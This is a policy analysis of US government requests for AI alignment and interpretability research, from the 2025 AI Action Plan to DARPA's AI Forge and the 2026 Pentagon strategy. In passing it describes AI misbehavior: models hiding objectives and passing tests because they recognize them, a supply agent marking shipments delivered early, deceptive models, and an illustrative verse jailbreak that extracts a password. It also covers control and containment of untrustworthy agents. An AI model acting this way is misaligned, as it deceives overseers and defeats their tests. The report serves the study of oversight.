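
| Request | Who acts? | On what? | How much money? | By when? | How is success judged? | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
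| Gladstone: alignment research | Partly: the US government | Alignment methods that would work on AGI | No sum | No date | No measure | 1 of 5 |
| Gladstone: licensing agency | Congress | An agency to make rules and license AI | No sum | Partly: a goal for four or more years ahead | Partly: an example target of 18 months | 2 of 5 |
| US-China commission: AGI program | Congress and the Pentagon | Partly: AGI, broadly defined | No sum | No date | Partly: acquiring AGI | 1 of 5 |
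| Hendrycks and colleagues: safety research | Partly: safety researchers | Partly: safety properties that do not improve as models get more capable | No sum | No date | Partly: share of computing power spent on safeguards | 0 of 5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: chip factories | Partly: national governments | Factories for advanced AI chips | No sum | No date | Partly: share of advanced chips made at home | 1 of 5 |

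Gladstone's alignment request scores as high as the call for a new Manhattan Project, so this comparison gives little support to the claim that alignment requests are vaguer. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a useful measure, the fraction of computing power that an AI project uses to improve its safeguards, but sets no target for it. With a target of a tenth, for example, inspectors could check whether a project complied.

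### Finding out how hard alignment is

Two 2025 papers from research groups, written for the same national-security officials, start from the question of whether anyone could control AGI. A government needs some idea of the answer before it races to build AGI, but the commission's recommendation does not address the question.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a single large project and proposes ways to run it more safely. It lists "Assess Alignment Difficulty" as a priority ahead of keeping the option to slow down and planning for the world after AGI. The project would continuously check whether it was on track to control systems more intelligent than people. Staff would report at regular intervals, when training passed set amounts of computing power, and when a model showed worrying abilities. Development would have to stop if it crossed a defined risk threshold,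 and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

Here the state of alignment research could decide whether the project continues. One possible check is to train a hidden objective into each new model and ask a separate team to find it, much as in IARPA's TrojAI program. If the team succeeded less often as the models grew more capable, leaders would have evidence that control was falling behind. The team would need researchers and computing power, so an order to measure the difficulty of alignment implies some funding for alignment research.

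The proposal's weakness is that the people running the race would also judge whether it was safe to continue. To address this, it would give staff protected ways to disagree, including formal dissent procedures and stronger whistleblower protection. Those measures help only if leaders listen, and the leaders of a project meant to beat China would always have a reason not to.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has studied misaligned AI for two decades, is more pessimistic. In a research agenda addressed to the national-security community, it argues that the present course of AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. It compares four possible futures:

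- light regulation, much as today;
- a US national project that races to build advanced AI;
- a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects;
- an international "off switch", which would give governments the means to halt dangerous AI work and eventually lead them to do so.

The institute considers only the off switch acceptable, so it rejects both the commission's Manhattan Project and the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors favor. Sabotage may delay a dangerous project without making the next one any safer, which is one reason to doubt deterrence.

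The institute does ask officials for research, but mostly on how to stop AI development, such as how to verify that a foreign data center is not secretly training a banned model. This work does not count as alignment research under the rule adopted earlier, so a count of alignment requests would include very little from one of the organizations most worried about misalignment.

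## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, four months after Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed deterrence. The plan never mentions AGI or the loss of control over AI. It describes Americans' low use of AI as a problem, especially in healthcare and other sectors where people distrust the technology or do not understand it. Even so, it requests interpretability research more clearly than either the 2021 commission or Biden's memorandum did.

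David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, developed the plan with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), according to Good Morning America (2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, more than 10,000 respondents had answered a public request for ideas, and the resulting proposals rely on tools federal agencies already have.

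### Research as a condition for using AI

The AI Action Plan makes this request under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It argues that developers understand in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes a model's behavior hard to predict, so the model is hard to use in defense or other settings where lives are at stake. The plan says research breakthroughs would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

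NSCAI made much the same argument in 2021, when it warned that commanders would not adopt systems that failed unpredictably. The argument suits an administration that wants faster adoption because it justifies the research as a way to use AI sooner, so even officials who think runaway AI is science fiction can fund the research.

The weakest step in the argument is from explaining a model to predicting it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they knew from experience what to expect. Testing could in principle make an AI system predictable in the same way, but tests cover only the conditions that testers think of. The coin-seeking agent described earlier succeeded every time until researchers moved the coin, and an enemy in war has good reason to create conditions that testers didn't try. Interpretability is therefore most useful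 to the military where nobody can test the conditions in advance.

The argument also treats an unpredictable model as a faulty tool. It leaves out the case where a model with a hidden objective passes every test because it recognizes the tests. The plan mentions possible "malicious behavior" only in AI systems from adversaries. Under the plan, CAISI should check these systems for backdoors.

The noun "alignment" appears three times in the plan, never in its technical sense. One use is in the passage on Chinese models mentioned earlier, another concerns matching workforce spending to important jobs, and the last concerns persuading allies to adopt American export controls. The omission probably did researchers little harm, because AI Forge, the program that grew out of this part of the plan, covers alignment problems.

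### The actions on interpretability

The plan's main action in this area is to "launch a technology development program" on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. The plan does not divide the work among the three, although they have different strengths.

Outsiders can more easily check whether an agency has launched a program than whether it has "prioritized" something. But DARPA could comply by launching a program of any size, and it could spend most of the money on defenses against attackers and very little on research into whether models pursue the right objectives.

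Another action gives the same three fields priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which OSTP writes to guide federal spending on AI research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inclusion in this plan is a research topic's first step toward an appropriation. However, the section just above calls for the same plan to prioritize research that will "advance the capabilities of AI". The Action Plan gives no guidance on choosing between the two priorities, so an agency could spend all its AI money on making models more capable and still claim to follow the strategic plan.

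The remaining action is a hackathon, for which the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should bring in "the best and brightest from U.S. academia". Participants would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security flaws and "use control", a term the plan does not define. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* compares the idea with Hack the Pentagon, a competition from the last year of the Obama administration. In such events, outsiders attack a system without damaging it and report what they find.

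A hackathon is better suited to finding a model's flaws than to explaining them. A graduate student might show in an afternoon that a model reveals a password when asked in verse, but working out what inside the model causes this could take a research group months. The event might help recruitment more than interpretability research, because it would introduce university researchers to the agencies that need them.

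The administration organized another AI contest that summer, the Presidential AI Challenge for schoolchildren and their teachers, which came out of an April 2025 executive order. According to ETO (2025), a data project at the same Georgetown center, the contest had a guidebook by August, a January 2026 deadline for entries and a national championship planned for June, with $10,000 for each champion. The Action Plan sets no date or prize for the scientists' hackathon.

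The plan gives no funding amounts or deadlines for its actions. The closest it comes to a schedule is a recommendation that CAISI convene meetings on AI evaluations at least twice a year. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That would have meant finishing by July 2026 at the latest.

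### Talent and model security in the same plan

Counts of the plan's actions vary. Good Morning America reported over 90, while Curl, who sorted the actions by agency in an online list, counted about 125 to 150, depending on how one treats joint work. Here, each bullet point under "Recommended Policy Actions" counts as one action, which gives 103 actions, one of them repeated word for word, under 30 headings.

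An action counts as a talent action if its main purpose is to train, recruit, place or study workers. It counts as a protection action if its main purpose is to stop outsiders from stealing AI models or compromising the data centers that run them. By these rules, the plan has 17 talent actions and 4 protection actions, compared with the 3 interpretability actions just described.

A looser counting rule changes the totals but not the order. Counting every action on AI-related cybersecurity would raise protection from 4 to 12, and adding the section on AI evaluations would raise interpretability from 3 to 8. Neither count measures funding, because a single bullet point can lead to a weekend event or a multiyear program.

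Most of the talent actions are for the general workforce. Under the plan, the Labor Department would fund retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and the Treasury would clarify which AI courses employers can pay for tax-free. Other actions would train electricians and the technicians who install cooling in data centers. Only two are specifically for AI specialists. One would have agencies lend experts to each other, and the other would have them prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The plan has no action on visas or immigration, which both NSCAI and Biden had treated as a main source of talent.

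Sam Howell, a researcher at CNAS, described this change in *Noteworthy* (2025), CNAS's staff comments on the plan. The Biden administration had concentrated on the skills needed to build advanced models and run chip factories, while the Trump administration was turning to the skills needed to use AI. Howell thought the country needed both. So much of the plan's detail on talent does not help a laboratory short of interpretability researchers. Even the recruitment action faces the problem, noted by Howell's colleague Michael Depp, that companies usually outbid the government for the best people.

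Only one of the four protection actions deals with the theft of companies' models. It recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help them guard against hackers, insiders "and others". The wording is broad enough that officials could comply by giving the companies one briefing a year on Chinese hackers or by stationing counterintelligence officers in their offices. The action does not mention model weights, which come up only in the plan's case for supporting models that anyone can download, where it explains why academics need access to them.

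That support could help interpretability research without the secure facilities that Gladstone AI had proposed, but only for models whose developers choose to release them.

Janet Egan of CNAS was more specific than the White House about theft. She wrote that companies lack the intelligence they need to defend themselves against sophisticated states, that the government should also help data center owners, and that mandatory security rules might eventually be needed.

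Two other protection actions concern data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, which must meet a stricter standard and resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The last protection action would keep foreign adversaries' equipment out of the infrastructure that AI depends on.

The table applies the five questions to the interpretability actions and to the clearest or most relevant actions on the other two subjects.

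| Action | Who acts? | On what? | How much money? | By when? | How is success judged? | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability program | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
| Priority in the research plan | OSTP | The same three fields | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
| Hackathon | Five federal bodies and academic partners | Partly: tests for four broad qualities | No sum | No date | No measure | 1 of 5 |
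| Protecting AI innovations | The Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Partly: collaboration against theft and other threats | No sum | No date | No measure | 1 of 5 |
| Standards for secure data centers | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Technical standards for high-security AI data centers | No sum | No date | Partly: resisting the most capable states | 2 of 5 |
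| Recruiting AI researchers | NIST, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and intelligence agencies | Hiring leading AI researchers | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | Labor Department | Studies of AI's effect on jobs | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |

The Action Plan describes its interpretability program, which DARPA would lead, more precisely than its action on model theft and as precisely as its talent actions, which are more numerous. This counts against the claim that officials are always vaguer about alignment research than about talent or weight security. CSET's (2025) tracker records who is responsible for each provision, who supports them, and what type of action they should take. It does not record funding, and the plan specifies no amount for any provision.

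Executive orders also covered some of the plan's subjects. Trump signed three around the time of the plan, on building data centers, ideological bias in AI, and exporting American AI. Two orders from April already covered workforce training. Interpretability and the protection of models had only the plan's recommendations.

### What research groups had asked for

CNAS had sent its priorities to OSTP a month earlier, in response to a request for advice on the strategic plan. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) reports that American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms. CNAS did not expect that money to cover every field, and asked federal agencies to fund "high-risk, high-reward projects" on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. Its summary of this funding request does not give an amount or name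 the agencies that should pay.

CNAS also wanted the government to fund research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly, because such research matters most if the assumption proves correct. This is a reason to develop methods for inspecting models far larger than any that exist today. Those methods may be the only ones that work if progress continues, though the government will have wasted some grants if it stalls.

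The Federation of American Scientists published two memos with more detail. Its interpretability memo, discussed earlier, also suggested encouraging the research without relying on grants, through prizes, tax credits, and government commitments to buy interpretable systems once they exist. The federation also proposed agreements under which agencies would attack AI models to find national-security weaknesses and interpretability specialists would then look for the cause.

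The memo's most unusual idea was to favor interpretable systems in federal purchasing by having agencies count ignorance of a system's inner workings as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose two companies offer software for analyzing satellite images, one for $10 million and the other for $10.5 million, and only the second can show how its model reaches conclusions. If the agency adds $1 million to the first bid for the risk, the second company wins. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for interpretability themselves. However, as the memo acknowledged, there is still no agreed way to rank systems by interpretability. The White House did change purchasing rules for language models, but to exclude those with "top-down ideological bias".

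The second memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), was the only one of these proposals to give a cost for research. It asked NSF to create a fellowship for early-career researchers. Some fellows would do research on AI security and reliability, and others would spend fixed terms awarding small, fast grants in the same field. The program would cost about $40 million a year, including grants, or $5 million to $10 million for a pilot within NSF's existing authority. The memo also proposed that DARPA and NSF jointly lead a consortium in which companies would provide access to their models and computing power and, in return, could sell products based on the results.

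The fellowship specifies the agency, the field and the cost, which covers three of the five questions, more than any action in the table above. It does not specify a start date. Kraprayoon wanted OSTP and NSF to publish an annual survey of progress, which would have partly covered the question of success.

Kraprayoon also suggested that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. That would have been $165 million to $330 million of the $3.3 billion that agencies requested for fiscal year 2025. Some of the money would have gone to protecting chips and model weights, which is not alignment research. The rest could still have far exceeded the $20 million that NSF had planned for its safety program over several years. But reallocation would have taken money from other AI researchers, who would have had good reason to oppose it.

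In *AI Action Plan RFI*, Bau and colleagues from universities and interpretability organizations called for NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing resources reserved for interpretability research. The Action Plan instead supports the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool for which interpretability researchers already had to compete with other researchers.

### How outside groups responded

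One of the most enthusiastic responses came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Brandie Nonnecke, described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. The plan's heading for this research begins with "Invest", but so do the headings on biosecurity and on AI in science, and none of them gives an amount. The three actions under it make up about 3 percent of the plan's total. An advocate has some reason to read a vague promise generously, since it is easier to press officials to keep a commitment than to make one.

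The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published comments from about a dozen researchers. Joe O'Brien welcomed the DARPA program and wanted it to include subjects that companies neglect, such as interactions among many AI agents. His colleague Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to fund research on securing the hardware in military data centers. Both requests were reasonable, but funding one from DARPA's budget could have left less for the other.

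The institute's staff were more specific about theft and talent than the White House had been. Christopher Covino wanted a federal program to share threat intelligence, faster declassification of that intelligence, and clear roles for the government's cybersecurity agencies. Cara Labrador proposed a reserve corps of AI experts who already hold security clearances and could help in a crisis. NSPM-11 ordered a similar reserve in 2026.

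O'Brien and Oliver Guest also wrote that the plan's focus on beating China downplays the risk of powerful AI systems operating outside anyone's control, which would threaten both countries. They suggested that Washington and Beijing agree to keep features that make current systems easier to supervise, such as reasoning written out in ordinary language. Such an agreement would cost little compared with a research program, but a supervisor would still need to know whether the written reasoning matched what the model was doing, which is a question for interpretability research.

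The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, responded to the plan with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which called the plan's recommendations on interpretability "modest given the potential risks" and argued for a dedicated national effort. It cited research showing that language models can deceive people, and a warning by researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that humans may be losing the ability to understand advanced models. Neither the plan nor AEI proposed a budget for this work.

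AEI also complained that about a third of the plan's actions had no lead agency, that the plan had no timelines, and that it was unclear whether new money would follow. The DARPA program did have a lead agency, so only the complaints about timelines and money apply to it. The Federation of American Scientists praised the plan's attention to interpretability, but its *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* warned that the plan would "remain aspirational" without funding, staff and clear timelines, and that cuts across the government were working against the plan's goals.

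Caleb Withers, who later co-wrote CNAS's paper on alignment, wrote in Noteworthy that the plan could also have an effect if national-security agencies sent companies "a demand signal for interpretable, controllable, and robust systems". The Pentagon could do this by refusing to buy systems that do not meet its standards. But it would first need to know how to test for those qualities, which is part of what the research program was supposed to discover.

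CAISI, which the plan mentions 17 times by IAPS's count, would do much of the testing. In November 2025, CSET analyst Jessica Ji wrote for ETO that CAISI already had a long list of priorities and might struggle to do everything the plan assigned it. According to IAPS, no law guaranteed CAISI's existence. DARPA was better placed to begin because it can start programs on its own authority.

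## AI Forge: the program the Action Plan asked for

The Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with CAISI and NSF as partners. DARPA announced that program, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026, with the same three subjects and partners. By late November, sixteen months after the plan, the program had a detailed research agenda and a call for proposals, but its public pages still showed no awards to researchers.

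### From workshop to call for proposals

The agencies began with a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA, eight frontier AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and they agreed on a list of research challenges. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. It does not mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities will do the work.

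Agencies that help choose a problem are more likely to use the solution. But the eight companies had some reason to favor problems they would otherwise have to pay to solve, and a list that needs their agreement may leave out research that could embarrass them.

DARPA published the list on June 1 and asked universities what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to reply. Each university had to send a single reply, authorized by its provost or head of research, and DARPA would not read replies from individual professors. Universities ranked the three subjects by interest and stated whether they had ever signed a subcontract on government terms within 30 days.

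DARPA received nearly 130 replies and treated them as evidence of "urgent, nationwide demand". They are weaker evidence than DARPA suggested, because a university had to write at most eight pages to join a list of possible grant recipients.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program, and a contractor called GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the award process. A university submits a summary of up to five pages, and a Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The winning teams have twelve months to do the research and must then demonstrate their results to the council. The first round had closed by August 27, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.

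### Why companies would not pay for it

DARPA argues that military and intelligence agencies, unlike other customers, may need AI systems that act faster than people can supervise, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. Companies neglect these problems, it says, because solving them brings no immediate profit. In NSF's announcement, the program's manager, Matthew Marge, adds that some research is hard for companies or universities to pursue alone because it needs both the companies' computing power and the universities' deep, mission-driven work.

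The argument about profit fits some of the challenges better than others. Few businesses need an AI agent that can separate files by classification level. But a bank whose agent moves money has the same interest as an air force in knowing why the agent acted and whether tests predict its behavior. DARPA expects the research to speed up the use of AI in industry, so the results must have some commercial value.

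A stronger argument is that the research is what DARPA calls "pre-competitive", meaning that it produces knowledge all the companies can use. If one company paid to develop a reliable test for hidden objectives and published it, its rivals could use the test immediately, so the company would bear the whole cost and gain no advantage over them. AI Forge's terms are consistent with this reasoning, because winning teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. The argument has limits, since some companies already publish interpretability research at their own expense.

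DARPA presents public money as a way to reduce the risk of failure until companies see a reason to invest, not as a permanent substitute for private money. A published target for later company spending would make that goal easy to check, but the agenda contains none.

### Fifteen challenges in three groups

The June agenda divides the research into three "thrusts" of five challenges each. The table describes each challenge in plain words and shows whether it counts as alignment research under the rule adopted earlier.

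| Thrust | Challenge | Alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions | Yes |
| Interpretability | Trace failures that emerge after many steps, without seeing inside the model | Yes |
| Interpretability | Produce explanations automatically and check that they are true | Yes |
| Interpretability | Reconstruct why an AI agent took a series of actions | Yes |
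| Interpretability | Check scientific results from systems that surpass human experts | Borderline |
| Control | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help | Yes |
| Control | Record the origin of every component, including those that other AI systems made | Borderline |
| Control | Contain agents that may not be trustworthy | Borderline |
| Control | Correct or pause an agent while it is working | Yes |
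| Control | Develop tests that predict an agent's behavior in real use | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand tampering with training data | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Defend against attackers who adapt, including other AI systems | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep groups of agents working when an attacker controls some of them | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Protect systems that keep learning after deployment | No |
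| Adversarial robustness | Measure robustness well enough to certify a system | No |

Seven challenges clearly count, and three are borderline. Containing an untrustworthy agent is control in the narrow technical sense, since it limits the damage the agent can do without changing its goals. Checking results that surpass human expertise could also count, because it resembles the "AGI-scalable" alignment research that Gladstone AI wanted, in which people must judge work they cannot fully follow.

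The control thrust is the clearest case of alignment research under another name, and an alignment researcher could apply for its funding with little change of subject. Its first challenge concerns "failures of intent", which DARPA distinguishes from ordinary software bugs. One kind is goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people want. For example, a supply agent rewarded for completed deliveries might mark shipments as delivered before they arrive. The other kind is goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere, as the coin-seeking agent did. The containment challenge goes further and refers to "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals depart from its operator's intent.

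### Finding causes inside a model

The first interpretability challenge is identifying what causes a model's answer. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input or the model is associated with the answer. Suppose a model labels a cargo ship a likely smuggler, and an explanation tool highlights the ship's flag. The flag may have caused the label, or it may only be correlated with whatever did. To find out, a researcher could find the part of the model that represents the flag, change it, and see whether the label changes.

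DARPA wants methods like this to work on large models and to predict what a mechanism will do in unfamiliar conditions. An analyst could then learn in advance that the model will misjudge ships that have recently changed flags. That goal goes beyond DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program, whose teams mostly built systems that gave users reasons for their outputs. The new agenda also warns that automatic explanations could be fluent but false and lead operators to trust a system too much.

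Teams will need to see inside the models they study, and the terms do not clearly guarantee that they can. DARPA promises universities access to frontier-scale models and computing power. In the first round, according to GovSignals, this meant cloud services, and each team estimated the computing or "model credits" it would need. Credits for sending questions to a company's model would not let a team change the model's internal parts. A team without internal access could still use models whose weights anyone can download, but it would then have to show that its findings also hold for the companies' best systems.

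### Models that stop and ask

In the first control challenge, DARPA asks for models that recognize the limits of their own competence and seek human help when the stakes are high. For example, a model that plans supply routes might be 95 percent confident that a road it has good data on is usable, but only 55 percent confident that a bridge is usable after a flood. It should plan to use the road but ask a human about the bridge. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, so that about 55 of every 100 bridges rated this way turn out to be usable. Possible techniques include further training and direct changes to the model's internal representations.

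Uncertainty about facts is only part of the problem, because a model that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it with high confidence and never defer to its operator. The coin-seeking agent, for example, could have run to the right with complete confidence. DARPA partly addresses this by asking for models that defer when their goals, constraints or surroundings change. To do so, the coin-seeking agent would have had to detect that the coin had moved and stop in response. Teams must also supply tests that show whether a model follows its operator's intent, and those may be harder to build than the deferring model itself.

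Stopping also slows an agent down, and an agent that stops too often is of little use in a fast military operation, though stopping rarely gives little protection. The agenda does not set an acceptable rate of interruptions, which would probably differ between a logistics office and an air-defense unit.

### Tests that predict behavior in the field

The last control challenge is weak testing. DARPA says standard tests do not credibly predict how agents perform in real use, partly because a capable agent may learn that it is being tested. Gladstone AI gave the same warning in 2024.

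DARPA wants researchers to test how an agent responds when they disrupt its situation. They might cut its connection halfway through a task or give it two conflicting orders. They would also look for deception and goals that drift over time, and estimate both average performance and the risk of rare catastrophic failures.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 uses in the field would produce about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the field resembles the tests and that the agent behaves the same way in both. If either assumption fails, interpretability could give researchers evidence about how the agent works that does not depend on its test scores.

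### A second set of challenges

DARPA roughly kept to its six-month schedule for revising the challenges. By November 25, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second round, under four thrusts. The new thrust, AI assurance, includes checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, a problem previously placed under interpretability. Adversarial robustness fell from five of fifteen challenges to two of nine, so a larger share of the agenda now concerns how systems behave when not under attack.

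One new control challenge is to "control autonomous R&D and experimentation". It appears under a question about keeping authority over agents as automated AI capabilities grow. Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed deterrence against AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, and AI Forge now gives universities a chance to study a related problem. The short title does not make clear whether the challenge covers AI systems that improve other AI systems or mainly automated laboratories in fields such as chemistry.

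### Who can apply

Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. Companies, consultants and other outside groups can join as partners with Riverside's approval, but national laboratories cannot take part. An independent nonprofit that specializes in interpretability would therefore need a university to apply on its behalf.

Each university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and cybersecurity has to choose between them before the Governing Council sees either idea. GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions in August, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley.

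Principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, can still be a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also file extra forms and identity documents and be approved before the pitch stage. These rules probably reduce the risk of espionage, though the results are meant to be public. They also limit who can lead projects in a field that relies heavily on foreign researchers.

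### How much money

DARPA's request for information described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first round capped the total budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, and the cap appears to apply to each project. Computing costs are separate and have no fixed limit. The Pentagon's MURI teams receive the same amount per year on average, but for five years, while an AI Forge team gets only one. A single year suits a team turning an existing method into a tool better than a team starting a long investigation, though teams can submit new proposals in later rounds.

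DARPA's program page gives no total budget, and NSF's announcement does not give its share of the cost. If the council funded ten projects in each of two rounds a year, all at the first-round limit, the program would cost $30 million a year, excluding computing. DARPA's phrase "several" awards a year suggests fewer projects. Even a lower cost would be large compared with NSF's earlier safety program, which planned $20 million over several years. It would be small for DARPA, whose *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports more than $2 billion in investment since 2018 through AI Next, a campaign that covered many kinds of AI.

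No award was visible by late autumn. The program's website showed no active projects in late August, and DARPA's page listed none in late October. The program's home page listed none on November 25, when it still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. Awards may have been under negotiation, since Riverside has to agree on a subcontract with each university. If the first projects start around the end of 2026, their twelve months will run until late 2027, more than two years after the Action Plan.

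| Question | Action Plan's recommendation | AI Forge by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | The same agencies, with Riverside Research and a Governing Council |
| On what? | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | Fifteen specific challenges, then a revised list of nine |
| How much money? | No sum | Partly: a limit for each project but no total |
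| By when? | No date | Twelve months per project, with new rounds about every six months |
| How is success judged? | No measure | Partly: teams demonstrate results, with no stated threshold |
| Answered in full | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

AI Forge is more precise than the Action Plan's recommendation, as one would expect once program managers take over from strategists. It still has gaps on total funding and the standard for success, both of which the Action Plan left open.

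### Larger sums elsewhere

As of July 2026, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission had $5 billion to apply AI to scientific discovery. Twenty AI Forge projects at the first-round limit would cost 0.6 percent of that. Even if all 129 participating institutions each won a project at that limit, the total would be about $194 million, or less than 4 percent of the Genesis funding.

The Genesis Mission also moved faster. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that the Energy Department has chosen projects in areas such as nuclear energy, mineral extraction and chip design for award negotiations. Carnegie Mellon will lead three of them. The University of Southern California will also lead three, according to *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards* (Brooks, July 23, 2026). Both universities belong to AI Forge, where each can submit only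 one proposal per round.

AI Forge and the Genesis Mission fund different things, so equal budgets would not necessarily make sense. Running AI on scientific data can require expensive computing and laboratory equipment, and interpretability may not yet have enough qualified researchers to spend billions well. But the Genesis Mission could make interpretability more valuable, because scientists will need to know whether they can trust its systems' results. Both rounds of AI Forge include that problem, though its budget is far smaller than the Genesis Mission's.

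For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by about 55 percent, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The proposed cut of $4.8 billion is 160 times the $30 million a year estimated above for AI Forge. Congress can reject the request, and DARPA could continue AI Forge from its own appropriation. But NSF grants support research and students across American universities, including some of the people AI Forge is meant to recruit. If Congress agreed to a cut of that size, the government could gain a dedicated interpretability program but lose more interpretability research in grants that nobody counts as interpretability funding.

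### The hackathon and the research plan

There is much less public evidence of the Action Plan's other two actions on interpretability. The hackathon does not appear in AI Forge's June agenda or on its website. Three of the five federal bodies that were supposed to hold it (CAISI, NSF and the Pentagon) are involved in AI Forge, so one might expect a mention if it were part of that program, but they could have organized it separately. Pitch Day is not a substitute, because teams there present research plans rather than attack AI systems.

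The evidence on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan is similar. The White House had collected advice on updating it before the Action Plan appeared. In June 2026, DARPA said its agenda drew on the workshop, the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote it, and did not cite an updated strategic plan. The White House may have finished an update by then, but DARPA did not need one to start.

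Other agencies may need the strategic plan more. Making interpretability a priority in the plan could prompt the Energy Department or NSF to request money for it in their own programs.

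## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the defense authorization acts

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy contains no request for interpretability research. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the six-page memorandum on January 9 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which contains Congress's own instructions to the department on AI.

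### The sentence on imperfect alignment

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the same passage, he called military AI a race, told officials to measure how quickly they adopt and update systems, and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI programs, to track deployment speed.

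Hegseth did not define alignment, and the sentence is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. CNAS interprets the sentence as being about AI models, as does The Decoder in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which also reports that a later Navy strategy adopts the same trade-off.

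If Hegseth did mean AI models, his position has a reasonable defense. A unit that waits two years for a better model may meet an enemy who did not wait, and soldiers using a system every day will find faults that laboratory tests miss. But nobody has measured the risk of waiting or the risk of using a flawed model, so nobody can show which is larger. Accepting a risk also does not rule out working to reduce it. In wartime, an air force may be right to fly an aircraft with a known fault while its engineers work to fix it.

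Two other orders in the Department of War strategy leave less time for testing. Hegseth wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster adoption and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by speed of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of AI's effect on military missions. But neither kind of measure would reveal a model that had learned the wrong objective but had performed well so far.

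### Seven projects

The strategy's main commitments are seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI;
- Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help manage battles, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution";
- Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulations;
- Open Arsenal, which aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours;
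- Project Grant, on deterrence;
- GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff;
- Enterprise Agents, for AI agents in office work.

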